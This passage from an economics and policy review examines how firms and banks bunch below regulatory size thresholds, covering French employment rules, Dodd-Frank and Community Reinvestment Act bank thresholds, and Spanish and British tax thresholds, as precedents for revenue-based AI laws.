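Gourio and Roys (2012) interpret the same pile-up differently in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost when it first reaches 50 employees, and a payroll tax each year it stays above the threshold. The one-off cost can keep a firm at 49 employees for some time, but it stops affecting hiring once the firm has paid it. Large firms paid it long ago, so the rules distort the economy less when a larger share of the total cost is one-off.

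Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had already employed 50 or more people at some point in the previous five years also tended to stay at 49. If the cost were purely one-off, those firms would have had nothing left to avoid. The duties suggest that the cost is partly one-off and partly recurring, since a firm sets up a council once but has to fund it and pay its members for their hours every year.

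### Minor and major inventions

Small firms that avoid growing may also have less reason to invent. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) matched tax returns from 1994 to 2007 with patent records for 182,347 firms that started with between 10 and 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly after that.

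Firms near 50 employees may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms reacted to changes in foreign demand. They measured growth in each exporter's existing markets, leaving out imports from France. For example, a firm that already sold cars to China in 2000 benefited from the growth in Chinese car buying regardless of its headcount.

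Among 20,640 manufacturers, a 10% increase in demand raised patenting by about 1.1% two years later. Aghion and colleagues then estimated the effect separately for firms with 45 to 49 employees. Patenting fell by about 3.7% at those firms and rose by 1.4% at the others, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The standard error on that difference is 2.2 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

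Aghion and colleagues' national estimate is shakier. They treated the rules as a tax on the profits of firms above the line, and inferred its size from how much more slowly patenting rises with headcount above 50 than below 45. They estimated that the tax is 2.6% and that it reduces innovation by 5.7%, lowers yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and does harm equivalent to losing at least 2.2% of consumption. They add this to the losses Garicano and colleagues found.

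The 2.6% estimate comes from two slopes, 1.801 (standard error 0.105) and 1.709 (standard error 0.038). Their difference, 0.092, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11. When Aghion and colleagues redrew the slopes at random to allow for this uncertainty, the middle half of the results ranged from a 1% to a 10.5% loss of innovation.

They also found that the rules deterred only incremental inventions. An invention that takes a firm from 49 employees to 52 brings new duties and little extra revenue, but the duties matter little if the invention takes the firm to 200. Among the 10% of patents that later patents cited most, the response to demand was only 0.2 points lower for firms just below the line, with a standard error of 0.8. Among the remaining patents, it was 6.3 points lower. A measure of novelty based on the text of the patents gave a similar result.

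This comparison is weaker than it looks because the most-cited patents are only about a tenth of the total. Even if the rules had discouraged them just as strongly as other patents, the estimate would have been only about 0.6 points lower, a difference too small to detect with a standard error of 0.8. There is fairly good evidence that the rules discourage minor inventions, but it leaves open whether they also discourage major ones.

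### The pile-up disappears from payroll records

All of these studies relied mainly or entirely on the headcount employers enter on their tax returns. French employers also file a payroll declaration for each employee, which the authorities use to calculate pensions and benefits. Payroll software produces these declarations, and errors can lead to heavy fines. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, who studied the French thresholds in 2010, noticed that the two sources differed for firms with around 50 employees but couldn't fully explain why.

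When Askenazy and colleagues used the payroll declarations to rebuild each firm's headcount under the tax form's definition, which is the average number of people employed on the last day of each quarter, the spike at 49 disappeared. Garicano and colleagues had also looked at payroll data and still found a break at 50, though a less clear one. Their full-time-equivalent figures left out almost a quarter of jobs, mainly short or low-paid ones, which Askenazy and colleagues included.

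Askenazy and colleagues then compared the two headcounts firm by firm. Few employers reported exactly the right number even when they had no reason to lie, though about half were within one person of it. The share reporting too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% as firms' true size approached 50. Underreporting by exactly one person jumped among firms with 50 employees, by two among firms with 51, and by three among firms with 52, all of which produced a reported headcount of 49. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 people above the threshold.

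If random errors in the payroll data had blurred a real spike, they would have run in both directions, and firms with 48 employees would often appear to have reported exactly one too many. Askenazy and colleagues found no such pattern, which also undermines the 2.3% estimate's assumption that errors in recorded headcounts are random.

Askenazy and colleagues don't say what share of the pile-up is under-reporting, but a rough calculation suggests that all of it could be. If there would normally be about 250 manufacturers at each size near 50, the 416 firms at 49 include about 166 too many. If an extra 20% of the firms at each size from 50 upwards reported 49 employees, each size would add 50 firms to the pile-up. The four sizes from 50 to 53 would then add 200, more than the whole excess.

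Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reporting mattered much. Employers who lied to the tax or social security authorities risked fines and prison, and the state had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every hundred firms with ten or more employees. The break at 50 also appeared among firms with no affiliates, so firms splitting themselves up couldn't explain all of it.

They also pointed to evidence that firms appeared to change what they did, not just what they reported. In firms just below 50 employees, people worked about 3.6% more hours a year, and investment per worker and measured productivity were unusually high. Under-reporting alone could produce some of this. If a firm with 51 employees declares 49, dividing its investment by the declared headcount makes investment per worker look 4% higher than it is. Productivity figures that use the declared headcount are inflated in the same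 way.

The threat of punishment was also weaker than it seemed. The headcount on the tax return generally had no effect on a firm's tax, so a false figure brought no penalty. The national statistics office noted that the tax authority didn't check the figure. Labour inspectors concentrated on undeclared workers and safety, and raised only a few dozen disputes a year about staff representation.

Firms benefited from under-reporting because employees and unions usually had only the declared headcount to rely on. That figure was public, but only the employer had the details needed to work out the legal count. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the true full-time-equivalent number reached 50. Profit sharing followed the same pattern.

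One court case shows how hard it was to challenge an employer's headcount. A firm refused to share its 2005 profits, claiming it had fewer than 50 employees. Its works council later hired an auditor, who counted 50.31 employees in November 2004 and 50.00 in January 2005, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98 and 49.67. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's supreme civil court finally ruled in their favour in 2017.

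### How much of the cost estimate survives

If most firms reporting 49 employees gave a false number, few of them were holding back on hiring. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 48 or 49 employees added about as many people over the next year as firms just above the threshold. They also found no pile-up of firms that had spent exactly 11 of the past 36 months at 50 or more employees, one month short of the duty to set up a works council.

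True headcounts did change slightly less from year to year just below 50 employees, which hints at a small effect on actual employment. Firms that under-reported had nearly caught up with comparable firms after ten years, but the two groups had been growing at different rates beforehand, so the catch-up doesn't prove the threshold was harmless.

Losing the spike weakens the 3.4% figure less than one might expect, because the figure depends mainly on the lower line above 50. Garicano and colleagues reported similar results when they ran their model on payroll data. Askenazy and colleagues say that the lasting drop above 50 disappears from those data too, but readers can't settle this by eye from their graphs, which run from 30 to 70 employees. Near 50, the number of firms normally falls by about 3.6% with each additional employee, so a 9% drop is only as large as the normal decline over two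 and a half employees and would be easy to miss.

Widespread non-compliance is a more serious problem for the 3.4% estimate. The model assumes that every firm above the line bears the cost of the rules, but more than half of firms with around 70 full-time employees had filed no report of a works council election. When wages are flexible, almost all of the loss comes from staff time and legal fees, and a firm that ignores the rules avoids most of these.

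Part of the cost is also a transfer from owners to workers. Firms that declared 50 or more employees earned about €1,100 less profit per employee than those just below, or about €55,000 for a firm of 50. Askenazy and colleagues attribute roughly €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing. That seems too high, because they put the council's budget at €29,000, when 0.2% of payroll for 50 people earning about €29,000 each is only €2,900. With that correction, the two duties account for about €30,000. Some €20,000 of it is profit sharing, which gives owners a strong reason to under-report but isn't a loss to France as a whole.

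Managers may also have personal reasons to avoid the rules. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, suggest that some dislike sharing control with employees, or don't want to set up a council when an increase in staff may be temporary. When researchers infer a company's costs from its behaviour, their estimates include these preferences as if they were expenses.

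The 3.4% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, although nobody has corrected it for under-reporting. There is much stronger evidence that the threshold changed how many employees firms declared, and that firms could avoid duties by declaring fewer. Payroll records offer little support for the common view that French employers turn down a fiftieth worker.

The innovation results need the same check. Aghion and colleagues used declared headcounts, so some of the firms that reported 45 to 49 employees had already passed 50. Firms that under-reported also tended to perform worse than similar firms that didn't, which could account for part of the dip in patenting just below the threshold. It's harder to see how under-reporting would explain the weak response to foreign demand, but repeating that test with payroll headcounts would show whether the result holds.

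## Slowing growth, then crossing by merger: American banks below $10 billion

A bank has less room to misstate its size than a French employer had, because it reports its total assets to federal regulators every quarter and examiners check its books. So the American banks that began to cluster just below $10 billion in assets after 2010 were probably holding down their real size rather than filing false figures. Most seem to have waited there for a time and then crossed the line quickly, usually by buying another bank.

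### What began at $10 billion and $50 billion

Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Act sorted banks into tiers by total assets, and the two lowest thresholds for large banks were $10 billion and $50 billion.

| Total assets | What the act added | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | Supervision by the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a cap on debit-card fees, yearly stress tests, a risk committee with independent directors | After a 2018 law, only banks above $250 billion had to run their own stress tests. The fee cap stayed. |
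| Over $50 billion | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, further stress tests, a yearly plan for winding the bank up | The 2018 law moved this line to $100 billion, and regulators spread the duties over several tiers in 2019. |

A stress test is a forecast of a bank's revenue, losses and capital in a bad economy, and the bank must publish the results. The consumer bureau enforces 19 sets of rules, and its examiners' manual is 924 pages long, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

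The fee cap is the duty whose cost is easiest to estimate. When a customer pays by debit card, the shop pays a fee to the customer's bank. A bank above $10 billion can charge no more than 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. On a $40 sale that is 23 cents, about half the average fee before the cap. Morgan and Yang cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that the cap costs the banks above the line about $10 billion a year together. Most of this cost, like that of French profit sharing, is a transfer, here to shops and their customers.

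*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) explains that the rules at $10 billion don't all measure size in the same way. The stress-test rule used a bank's average assets over four quarters. The fee cap looks only at assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank could in principle shrink for December and grow again in January. The consumer bureau uses the lowest of the last four quarters, so one quarter below $10 billion is enough to keep a bank out. Leaving was harder for banks already above the line in June 2011, which had to report less than $10 billion for four quarters in a row.

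The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that a single asset threshold is objective and transparent but can create "cliff" effects, also called notches.

### Fewer banks crossed

Morgan and Yang collected quarterly reports from banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, over roughly five years on either side of the act. The share of reports showing less than $10 billion rose from 48% before the act, about what an even spread would produce, to 77% afterwards. They found no such shift in the ranges from $7 billion to $9 billion or from $11 billion to $13 billion.

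They also checked, for each report from a bank with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets, whether the bank spent the next four quarters above $10 billion. This was true of 25 of 167 reports (15%) before the act and 16 of 217 (7%) after it.

These figures count the same bank again every quarter, so a bank that stayed at $9.6 billion for three years would supply 12 of the 217 reports. The figures may reflect only a few dozen separate decisions. The comparison of crossing rates also has no control group, and a general slowdown in bank growth after the crisis would lower the rate too.

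Alvero and colleagues found that for every bank with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, there were 1.09 banks with $10 billion to $11 billion before the act and 0.42 after it. Banks didn't cluster just below $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the clustering just below $10 billion.

The other part needs a comparison with banks further from the line. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) make this comparison in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*. Banks just below a threshold grew their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. An event study of investors' reactions to news of the law also suggested that they expected higher net costs for banks above the thresholds.

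### Waiting, then buying another bank

Slower growth could mean that banks had decided to stay below $10 billion or that they were delaying crossing it. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that they were mostly delaying. Banks grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, then faster as they crossed it.

The banks slowed their growth mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. Deposits fund most of a bank's assets, so a bank that offers savers a slightly lower interest rate soon has fewer assets than it otherwise would. The banks did not close branches. While they waited, they added less to their investment portfolios and reported a lower return on assets.

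Ballew and colleagues count 93 banks that had grown to at least $8 billion at some point before 2015, of which only three remained below $10 billion at the end of 2016. If the 93 include banks that had crossed $10 billion before the act, the share that stayed below would be higher among the banks that had to decide whether to cross, but probably still small.

Banks can cluster just below $10 billion even if nearly all of them eventually cross, because they may only be delaying. Suppose ten banks a year reach $9 billion, and the law causes each to cross $10 billion two years later than it otherwise would. At any moment there would be twenty extra banks below the threshold, although all of them would eventually cross. A snapshot of firm sizes can't distinguish this from twenty banks that have stopped growing for good, and the economic harm is very different in the two cases.

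The banks that crossed mostly did so by acquisition, and the arithmetic of a notch suggests why. Take a bank with $10 billion in assets that earns 1.6% on them and would face $8 million a year in new duties. Here C/m is $500 million in assets. A bank that grows by $300 million a year would still be inside that range a year after crossing, whereas an acquisition takes it past the whole range on the day the deal closes. (A fast-growing AI developer could probably clear the range without buying anyone.)

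The notch also changes which deals are worth doing. A buyer has to finance the purchase, so it keeps only part of the acquired bank's profit. If it keeps 0.3% of the acquired assets each year, it needs to buy about $2.7 billion in assets to cover $8 million in duties. A $1 billion purchase that would make sense for a bank with $7 billion in assets therefore doesn't for one with $9.5 billion, because it would take that bank across the line. Ballew and colleagues found that the acquisitions that took banks across the line involved larger targets, as this predicts, and were also riskier. A rule meant to make banks safer may therefore have pushed some of them into riskier purchases, though nobody has shown that these deals turned out worse.

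It seems to have been widely known in the industry that banks waited for a merger before crossing $10 billion. Morgan and Yang mention "plenty of anecdotes" about this and suggest the pile-up below the threshold may have been only temporary. Bindal and co-authors, whose 2020 work Ballew and colleagues discuss, concluded that size thresholds can encourage the banks below them to grow. That finding is compatible with a pile-up if banks hold back at first and then cross the threshold in one large step.

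The Ballew study largely compares banks of different sizes with each other, which is a weakness. When Ballew and colleagues added controls for each bank's lasting characteristics, their estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. The sequence of slowing, waiting and buying fits the incentives and the anecdotes well, but the statistical case for it rests on a modest number of banks. There is even less evidence at the higher thresholds, where Ballew and colleagues found only 25 acquisitions by banks near $50 billion and four by banks near $250 billion.

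### What the pile-up implies about cost

Alvero and colleagues used the pile-up to estimate what the duties cost. They treat regulation as a tax on profit that starts at the threshold, and look for the marginal bank, the largest one that would still rather stop at the line than cross it. If d is the natural logarithm of that bank's unregulated size divided by the threshold, the tax is

τ = 1 − (1 + d)e^(−d).

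For 2010 to 2018, they estimated that the marginal bank at the $10 billion line would have had about $10.97 billion in assets, which gives a d of 0.093 and a tax of 0.41% of annual profit. At $50 billion, the marginal bank would have had about $52.4 billion, which adds another 0.11% of annual profit. The standard errors of the two tax estimates are 0.07 and 0.05 percentage points, so the estimate at $50 billion is much less certain relative to its size.

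A bank with $50 billion in assets earns about $800 million a year, so 0.52% of its profit is $4.16 million, or the pay of 52 compliance officers. The estimate doesn't seem to have changed much in the final version of the study, which Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) published in the *Review of Financial Studies*. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) summarises the study's result as about $4 million a year for a bank just above $50 billion, of which $1 million comes from the $50 billion threshold.

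Most of that $4 million is an extrapolation. The pile of banks just below $10 billion is evidence of the cost for banks of about that size, where 0.41% of profit is only about $650,000. Alvero and colleagues assume that the cost grows in proportion to profit, so the same duties would cost a $50 billion bank five times as much as a $10 billion bank. If the duties cost a fixed sum, the total for the larger bank would be about $1.5 million.

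Bankers give much higher figures. A table in an earlier version of the study (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) lists four estimates of the cost of Dodd–Frank as a share of profit: 9.9% from a *Bank Director* magazine survey, 1.8% from the American Action Forum, 1.1% based on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's figures for the cost of new hires, and 0.9% from JPMorgan and Citigroup figures. Columbia Business School, where two of the three economists worked, announced the study under the headline *Avoiding a Future Bank Collapse: Banks Exaggerate Their Regulatory Costs* (2023).

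The surveys are certainly poor evidence. The 9.9% comes from ten banks, which had every reason to complain. But the headline compares different things. The surveys asked about the whole act, while a pile-up reflects only the duties that begin at the line. If a rule costs a bank with $9 billion as much as one with $11 billion, no bank can avoid it by staying small, and it leaves no trace in the distribution. The Baker Institute's *Costs of Compliance With the Dodd-Frank Act* estimates that the act raised banks' compliance costs by more than $50 billion a year, and finds that non-salary expenses rose more at small banks than at large ones. (The American Action Forum's figure, which Columbia's announcement presents as banks' own reports, is listed in the study as an estimate from the *Federal Register*.)

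The 0.41% also looks low compared with the effect of the fee cap. The cap cuts a bank's debit-card fees by about half, so a bank that had collected $1.3 million a year would lose $650,000 from the cap alone. Most retail banks with $10 billion in assets probably collect much more than that, and they also face the consumer bureau and the stress tests.

The low figure comes largely from the model's assumption that a bank has to pay ever higher interest rates to attract more deposits, so the last assets it adds earn almost nothing. The marginal bank would earn 1.62% on $10.97 billion, or $177.8 million. If it stops at $10 billion, it can pay depositors less, so its margin rises to 1.77% and it earns $177.0 million. Giving up nearly $1 billion in assets therefore loses it about $0.7 million a year. If every dollar it gave up had earned the average margin, the same pile-up would imply a loss of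 $15.8 million, or about 9% of its profit, which is close to the *Bank Director* figure.

The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since a bank that earned its full margin on every new dollar would have grown faster. But the model predicts that waiting banks earn a higher return on their assets, because they have shed their most expensive deposits, whereas Ballew and colleagues found a lower return. The lower return could partly reflect early spending on compliance staff. It could also mean that waiting costs banks more than the model implies, in which case the duties also cost more.

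Inertia would also raise the estimate. If half the banks near the line couldn't adjust their size, as with many of the taxpayers in Pakistan, the same number of banks just below it would imply that the others had moved about twice as far. The cost rises roughly with the square of that distance, so a marginal bank at $12 billion instead of $11 billion would imply a tax of about 1.5%, in the same range as the middle estimates on the list.

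Banks' financial accounts give inconclusive evidence of how much the duties cost. Alvero and colleagues compared banks that were above $10 billion in mid-2010 with those below it, and found no significant rise in staff, salaries, legal fees or other administrative spending at the larger banks after the act. The accounts leave out some costs, such as that of holding more capital, and the banks facing the highest costs may have avoided crossing the threshold. Still, if the duties had taken a tenth of profit, some of that cost would probably appear in the accounts.

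The wider damage in their model is very small. Bank lending falls by 0.065% and the output of firms that depend on banks by 0.02%. These figures depend on the low estimate of the cost. The model also treats all borrowers as alike, so it can't show whether the losses fall on particular people.

### Borrowers turned away below $250 million

A much lower threshold offers better evidence on who else is harmed when banks stay below a threshold. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages banks to lend in the poorer neighbourhoods where they operate. Regulators rate each bank's record and consider it when the bank applies to open a branch or buy another bank. In 1995 they split banks into two groups at $250 million in assets. Small banks had a simplified review of their lending every five years. Large banks had a review every two years that also covered their investments and branches, and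 they had to publish where they made their small-business loans.

A bank counted as small if it had less than $250 million on December 31 of either of the two previous years, so it counted as large only after two consecutive year-ends at or above that amount.

*Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) found a pile-up of banks below $250 million from 1996 to 2004, with none before the reform and none at $150 million or $350 million. For its counterfactual, the paper used the distribution of bank sizes from before the threshold existed instead of a fitted curve, which gave an excess of 598 yearly observations. A fitted polynomial gave 410, almost a third fewer. The old distribution may overstate the excess, because ordinary growth over the decade would also have moved banks towards $250 million. Both estimates are too large to be chance.

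They then followed the banks that had between $200 million and $250 million in assets in 1994. After the reform, these banks' inflation-adjusted annual growth was 4.4 percentage points lower than that of other banks with less than $350 million, and 2.4 points lower than that of all banks. Both effects are large, since average growth in the sample was 5.6%. The groups' growth did not differ before 1995.

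Because the threshold was a fixed dollar amount, inflation affects how long such a slowdown keeps a bank below it. With prices rising 2.5% a year, a bank with $225 million would have reached the threshold in a little over a year at the average growth rate and in nearly three years at the reduced rate.

Unlike the banks near $10 billion in the Ballew study, these banks cut back on lending. Their loan growth fell by 5.2 points. Cespedes and colleagues also examined 1.23 million mortgage applications, some of which counted towards a bank's rating because the borrower or the neighbourhood had a low or moderate income. At banks just below the line, the approval rate for these applications fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points relative to other applications. Other banks in the same areas did not make up the difference. So a law meant to increase lending to poorer borrowers led some banks to lend them less,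 because those banks had found it worthwhile to stay out of its stricter tier. (Other research generally finds that the act as a whole increased lending.)

The mortgage result is fairly convincing because it compares two kinds of loans at the same bank in the same period. The effects on small businesses and patents are harder to attribute to the threshold. In counties with more branches of the affected banks, the share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees fell slightly, by about as much as it had already been falling every eight months. Patents granted to individuals fell by 4.1% to 4.4%. Cespedes and colleagues reason that lone inventors, like small firms, rely on small banks for loans, but they did not trace any inventor's loan.

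The banks' net interest income rose relative to their loans, and fewer of those loans went bad. The banks seem to have dropped their least profitable borrowers first, as the Alvero model would predict. By contrast, Ballew and colleagues found lower returns at $10 billion.

Economists disagree about whether borrowers were also hurt at the $10 billion threshold. Bouwman and colleagues report slower loan growth and higher interest rates. Ballew and colleagues object that the evidence on rates comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly and which mostly involve the largest banks. They looked at small-business lending and two other measures of loan rates, and found no change in any of them. In their account, the banks waiting below the threshold bought fewer securities and kept lending. A bank with plenty of securities can stay below a threshold without turning away borrowers,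 so the harm may depend on what else a firm can cut.

### When the lines moved

If duties cause a pile-up, it should shrink when lawmakers remove those duties. Congress relaxed the rules in May 2018, and Alvero and colleagues repeated their estimate with data up to the end of 2019. The implied cost at $10 billion fell by about half, to 0.22% of profit, which fits with Congress ending the stress tests but keeping the fee cap. At $50 billion it fell to almost zero (0.003%). They had less than two years of data from after the change, and the standard error on the new $10 billion figure is 0.1 percentage points, so the drop at $10 billion could be considerably larger or smaller than half.

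The larger change was to the $50 billion threshold for stricter standards, which the 2018 law raised to $100 billion, as the law firm Davis Polk's *Final Tailoring Rules for U.S. Banking Organizations* (2019) describes. Regulators then divided the banks above the new threshold into four categories, mainly by size but also by risk measures such as short-term funding and international activity. The new capital and liquidity rules took effect on December 31, 2019, according to the Federal Register's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019).

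| Total assets | Main additions from 2020 |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | Stress tests by the supervisor every two years, liquidity requirements |
| $250 billion | Yearly tests by the supervisor, the bank's own tests every other year, an extra limit on borrowing, tighter liquidity management |
| $700 billion | Yearly tests of both kinds, stricter liquidity rules, and market losses on some securities count against capital |

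The fourth category covers the banks that regulators consider important to the whole global financial system, and it has the strictest rules.

The Cleveland Fed compared the sizes of large banks before and after this change, using quarterly data from 2016 to 2023. Under the old rules, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. That share fell after the $50 billion threshold was removed, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but after 2019 they bunched below $100 billion. Banks also bunched below $250 billion, though less strongly. At that threshold, the rules mostly tighten existing duties instead of adding new ones.

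After the thresholds changed, there were fewer banks just below $50 billion and more just below $100 billion. A general trend in banking would not easily produce both changes, so this is good evidence that the duties caused the clustering. The test may understate the change at $50 billion, because Congress had dropped that threshold more than a year before the "before" period ended.

The new pile-ups come from very few banks, though. Two banks that spent four years at around $90 billion would account for 32 quarterly observations. The increase near the $100 billion threshold is also at about $90 billion, further below the threshold than one would expect if banks were trying to get as close as they could. They may have wanted a cushion, since customers can deposit large sums without warning. Pandemic relief payments and inflation also enlarged bank balance sheets in these years, and could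 have moved a few banks from $70 billion to $90 billion regardless of the rules.

The new thresholds also didn't stop banks from growing. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it. Four crossed $250 billion after the change, compared with two before. The Cleveland Fed didn't draw conclusions from such small differences. It also left out the $700 billion threshold because only six banks had between $600 billion and $800 billion in assets.

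An earlier change to the community-lending rules, in 2005, moved banks with between $250 million and $1 billion in assets to a lighter test, which freed 1,508 banks from the full one. The pile-up at $250 million disappeared, as expected, but Cespedes and colleagues found that no new one formed at $1 billion. They suggest that banks near $1 billion had already set up the staff and systems for the full test, so they had little left to save by staying small. If so, much of the cost was one-off, as in Gourio and Roys's account of the French rules.

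Similarly, banks that were above $50 billion before 2018 had already built what the stricter rules required, yet banks seem to have clustered below the new $100 billion threshold. Stress tests and liquidity rules may cost more to comply with each year than a community-lending review does. A bank can pay for a reporting system once, but it has to hold extra liquid assets for as long as it stays above the threshold.

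## Keeping reported revenue low: tax, audit and disclosure thresholds

A firm approaching a revenue threshold can sell less, as the American banks took in fewer deposits, or it can under-report its revenue, as French employers under-reported their staff numbers. Revenue thresholds and thresholds that trigger disclosure are the closest precedents for the $500 million threshold in the AI laws, which is based on revenue and mostly triggers duties to publish and report information.

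### Avoiding the tax inspectors

In 1995, Spain's tax authority set up a special unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue. A firm that crosses this threshold pays the same tax rates and files the same forms as before, but the unit has more auditors per taxpayer, and more experienced ones, so it is more likely to notice a false return. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) studied the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007.

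The excess of firms began at about €5.7 million, and the shortage above the threshold extended to about €6.5 million. On average, firms in the affected range reported €94,000 less than they otherwise would have, or about 1.6% of their revenue. That average includes firms that didn't respond to the threshold. Firms that did respond cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000. If the lower estimate is right, about two-thirds of the firms with a reason to cut their reported revenue didn't do so.

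Spain also taxed profits at a rate five percentage points lower for firms with revenue below a limit, which rose over the years from €1.5 million to €8 million. Firms didn't cluster below that limit. The lower rate would have saved a firm with €6 million in revenue and a declared profit margin of 5% at most €15,000 a year, so escaping the inspectors was probably worth more to many firms.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined firms' spending on materials and wages as shares of revenue to find out whether firms were selling less or hiding sales. Firms that limit real output to stay below the threshold are more productive than other firms with similar revenue and need fewer inputs for the same sales, so both shares should be low just below the threshold and jump just above it. If firms only hide sales, both shares should look too high just below the threshold, because the spending is real but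 the declared revenue is too small. Firms that also invent purchases and pay some wages off the books would show a third pattern.

| What firms below the line do | Materials share above the line | Wage share above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide sales only | Lower | Lower |
| Hide sales, overstate purchases, understate wages | Lower | Higher |
| Spanish data | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

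The data match the third pattern, and firms had a motive for each part of it. Overstating purchases reduces both profit tax and value-added tax, and payroll taxes were 38% of wages.

Alternatively, firms with large payrolls may find it harder to hide sales, because an employee might report the evasion. Such firms would then honestly report revenue above the threshold, which would raise the wage share there. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because industries with more employees per firm didn't have smaller pile-ups. That comparison covers only 16 industries and can't show how firms within an industry differ. Still, real cuts in output alone can't explain the drop in the materials share, so at least part of the response was false reporting.

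Under-reporting also seems to have been common far below the threshold. Declared taxable profit was about 5% of revenue for firms below €6 million and 6% for firms above it, and the difference persisted well away from the threshold. Firms therefore valued staying below it in large part because doing so protected tax evasion already under way. An AI developer that understated its revenue to stay below $500 million would have no such evasion to protect unless it was also cheating on its taxes, so the size of the Spanish response is a poor guide to what developers would do.

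The response was about twice as large in industries that sell mainly to other businesses. In metalworking, transport and specialised construction, the average reduction was €110,000 to €150,000, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases to claim tax back, and Spanish firms must file a form listing their dealings with customers and suppliers. With these records, more inspectors can catch more hidden sales. A restaurant's customers rarely keep receipts, so even skilled inspectors would find little evidence of hidden sales.

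### Registering without having to

British firms near the registration threshold for value-added tax (VAT) showed the opposite pattern, as those selling to households clustered more heavily just below it. The threshold rose from £58,000 of annual sales in 2004 to £81,000 in 2014. A firm above it must add VAT to its prices, at a standard rate of 20% by 2014, and pass it on to the government.

*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, by Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, uses linked VAT and corporation tax records for 968,353 companies between 2004 and 2015. The excess number of companies just below the VAT registration threshold was 1.361 times the number the fitted curve predicted in a £1,000 band, with a standard error of 0.202. This corresponds to an average reduction in reported revenue of about £1,400, or roughly 2% of the threshold, which is close to the Spanish figure. Liu and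 colleagues found some signs of under-reporting but didn't try to separate it from real reductions in sales.

Yet on average 43% of the companies below the threshold had registered. Some may have registered in a good year and then shrunk, but almost half of those that were registered and below the threshold in 2004 still were three years later.

Firms below the VAT threshold can have a reason to register voluntarily, because a registered firm can reclaim the VAT it pays on its own purchases. Suppose a firm with £70,000 in sales buys £30,000 of supplies and pays £6,000 in VAT on them. If it sells to registered businesses, it can add £14,000 in VAT to its bills at no cost to its customers, who reclaim it. The firm is then £6,000 better off, because it reclaims the VAT on its supplies. If it sells to households that will pay no more than £70,000 in total, it has to take £11,667 in VAT out of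 its own revenue, which leaves it £5,667 worse off after it reclaims the £6,000.

The companies' choices mostly fit this account. Liu and colleagues estimated that a company was 4.9 percentage points more likely to register voluntarily if its purchases were one standard deviation higher relative to sales, and 4 points less likely if its industry's share of sales to households was one standard deviation higher. Companies in more competitive industries, where it is harder to pass a tax on to customers, also registered less often. The effect of household sales disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time. However, they had the share of household sales only by industry, and it changes little from year to year, so this test had little variation from which to detect an effect.

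Among companies unlikely to register voluntarily, the excess was about 1.4 in the industries that sold most to households and 0.5 in those that sold least. In Britain, selling to businesses removed the reason to stay below the threshold, because those customers could reclaim the tax. In Spain, it made firms more eager to stay below the threshold, because the customers' records helped inspectors. The effect of a threshold therefore depends partly on what a firm's customers gain or lose when the firm crosses it.

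In Britain, the tax itself seems to have mattered more to firms than compliance costs. Liu and colleagues contrast this with research from Finland, where the threshold was only €8,500 and compliance costs were the main reason firms stayed below it.

### Paying to keep accounts private

Avoiding VAT or tax inspectors saves a firm money directly. Researchers can use European rules on company accounts to test whether firms also stay below thresholds to avoid disclosure that costs almost nothing to prepare. In Britain and Germany, a small private company had to publish only a shortened balance sheet, while a medium-sized one also had to publish an income statement, which shows how profitable it is. Companies of every size generally had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities anyway, so the main disadvantage of publishing them was that rivals could read them and learn,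 for example, whether a new product was selling.

In *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (2018), Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya examined 503,666 observations within 2% of a size limit, from 12 countries between 2003 and 2011. Governments changed many of the limits during those years, so Bernard and colleagues could compare the same size range with and without a rule. In some countries, audit and fuller disclosure requirements also began at different sizes, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each separately.

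By one estimate, at least 8% of companies that would otherwise have been just above a size threshold reduced their assets to avoid publishing an income statement, and about 4% did so to avoid an audit. Requirements to publish a cash flow statement or other details had no clear effect.

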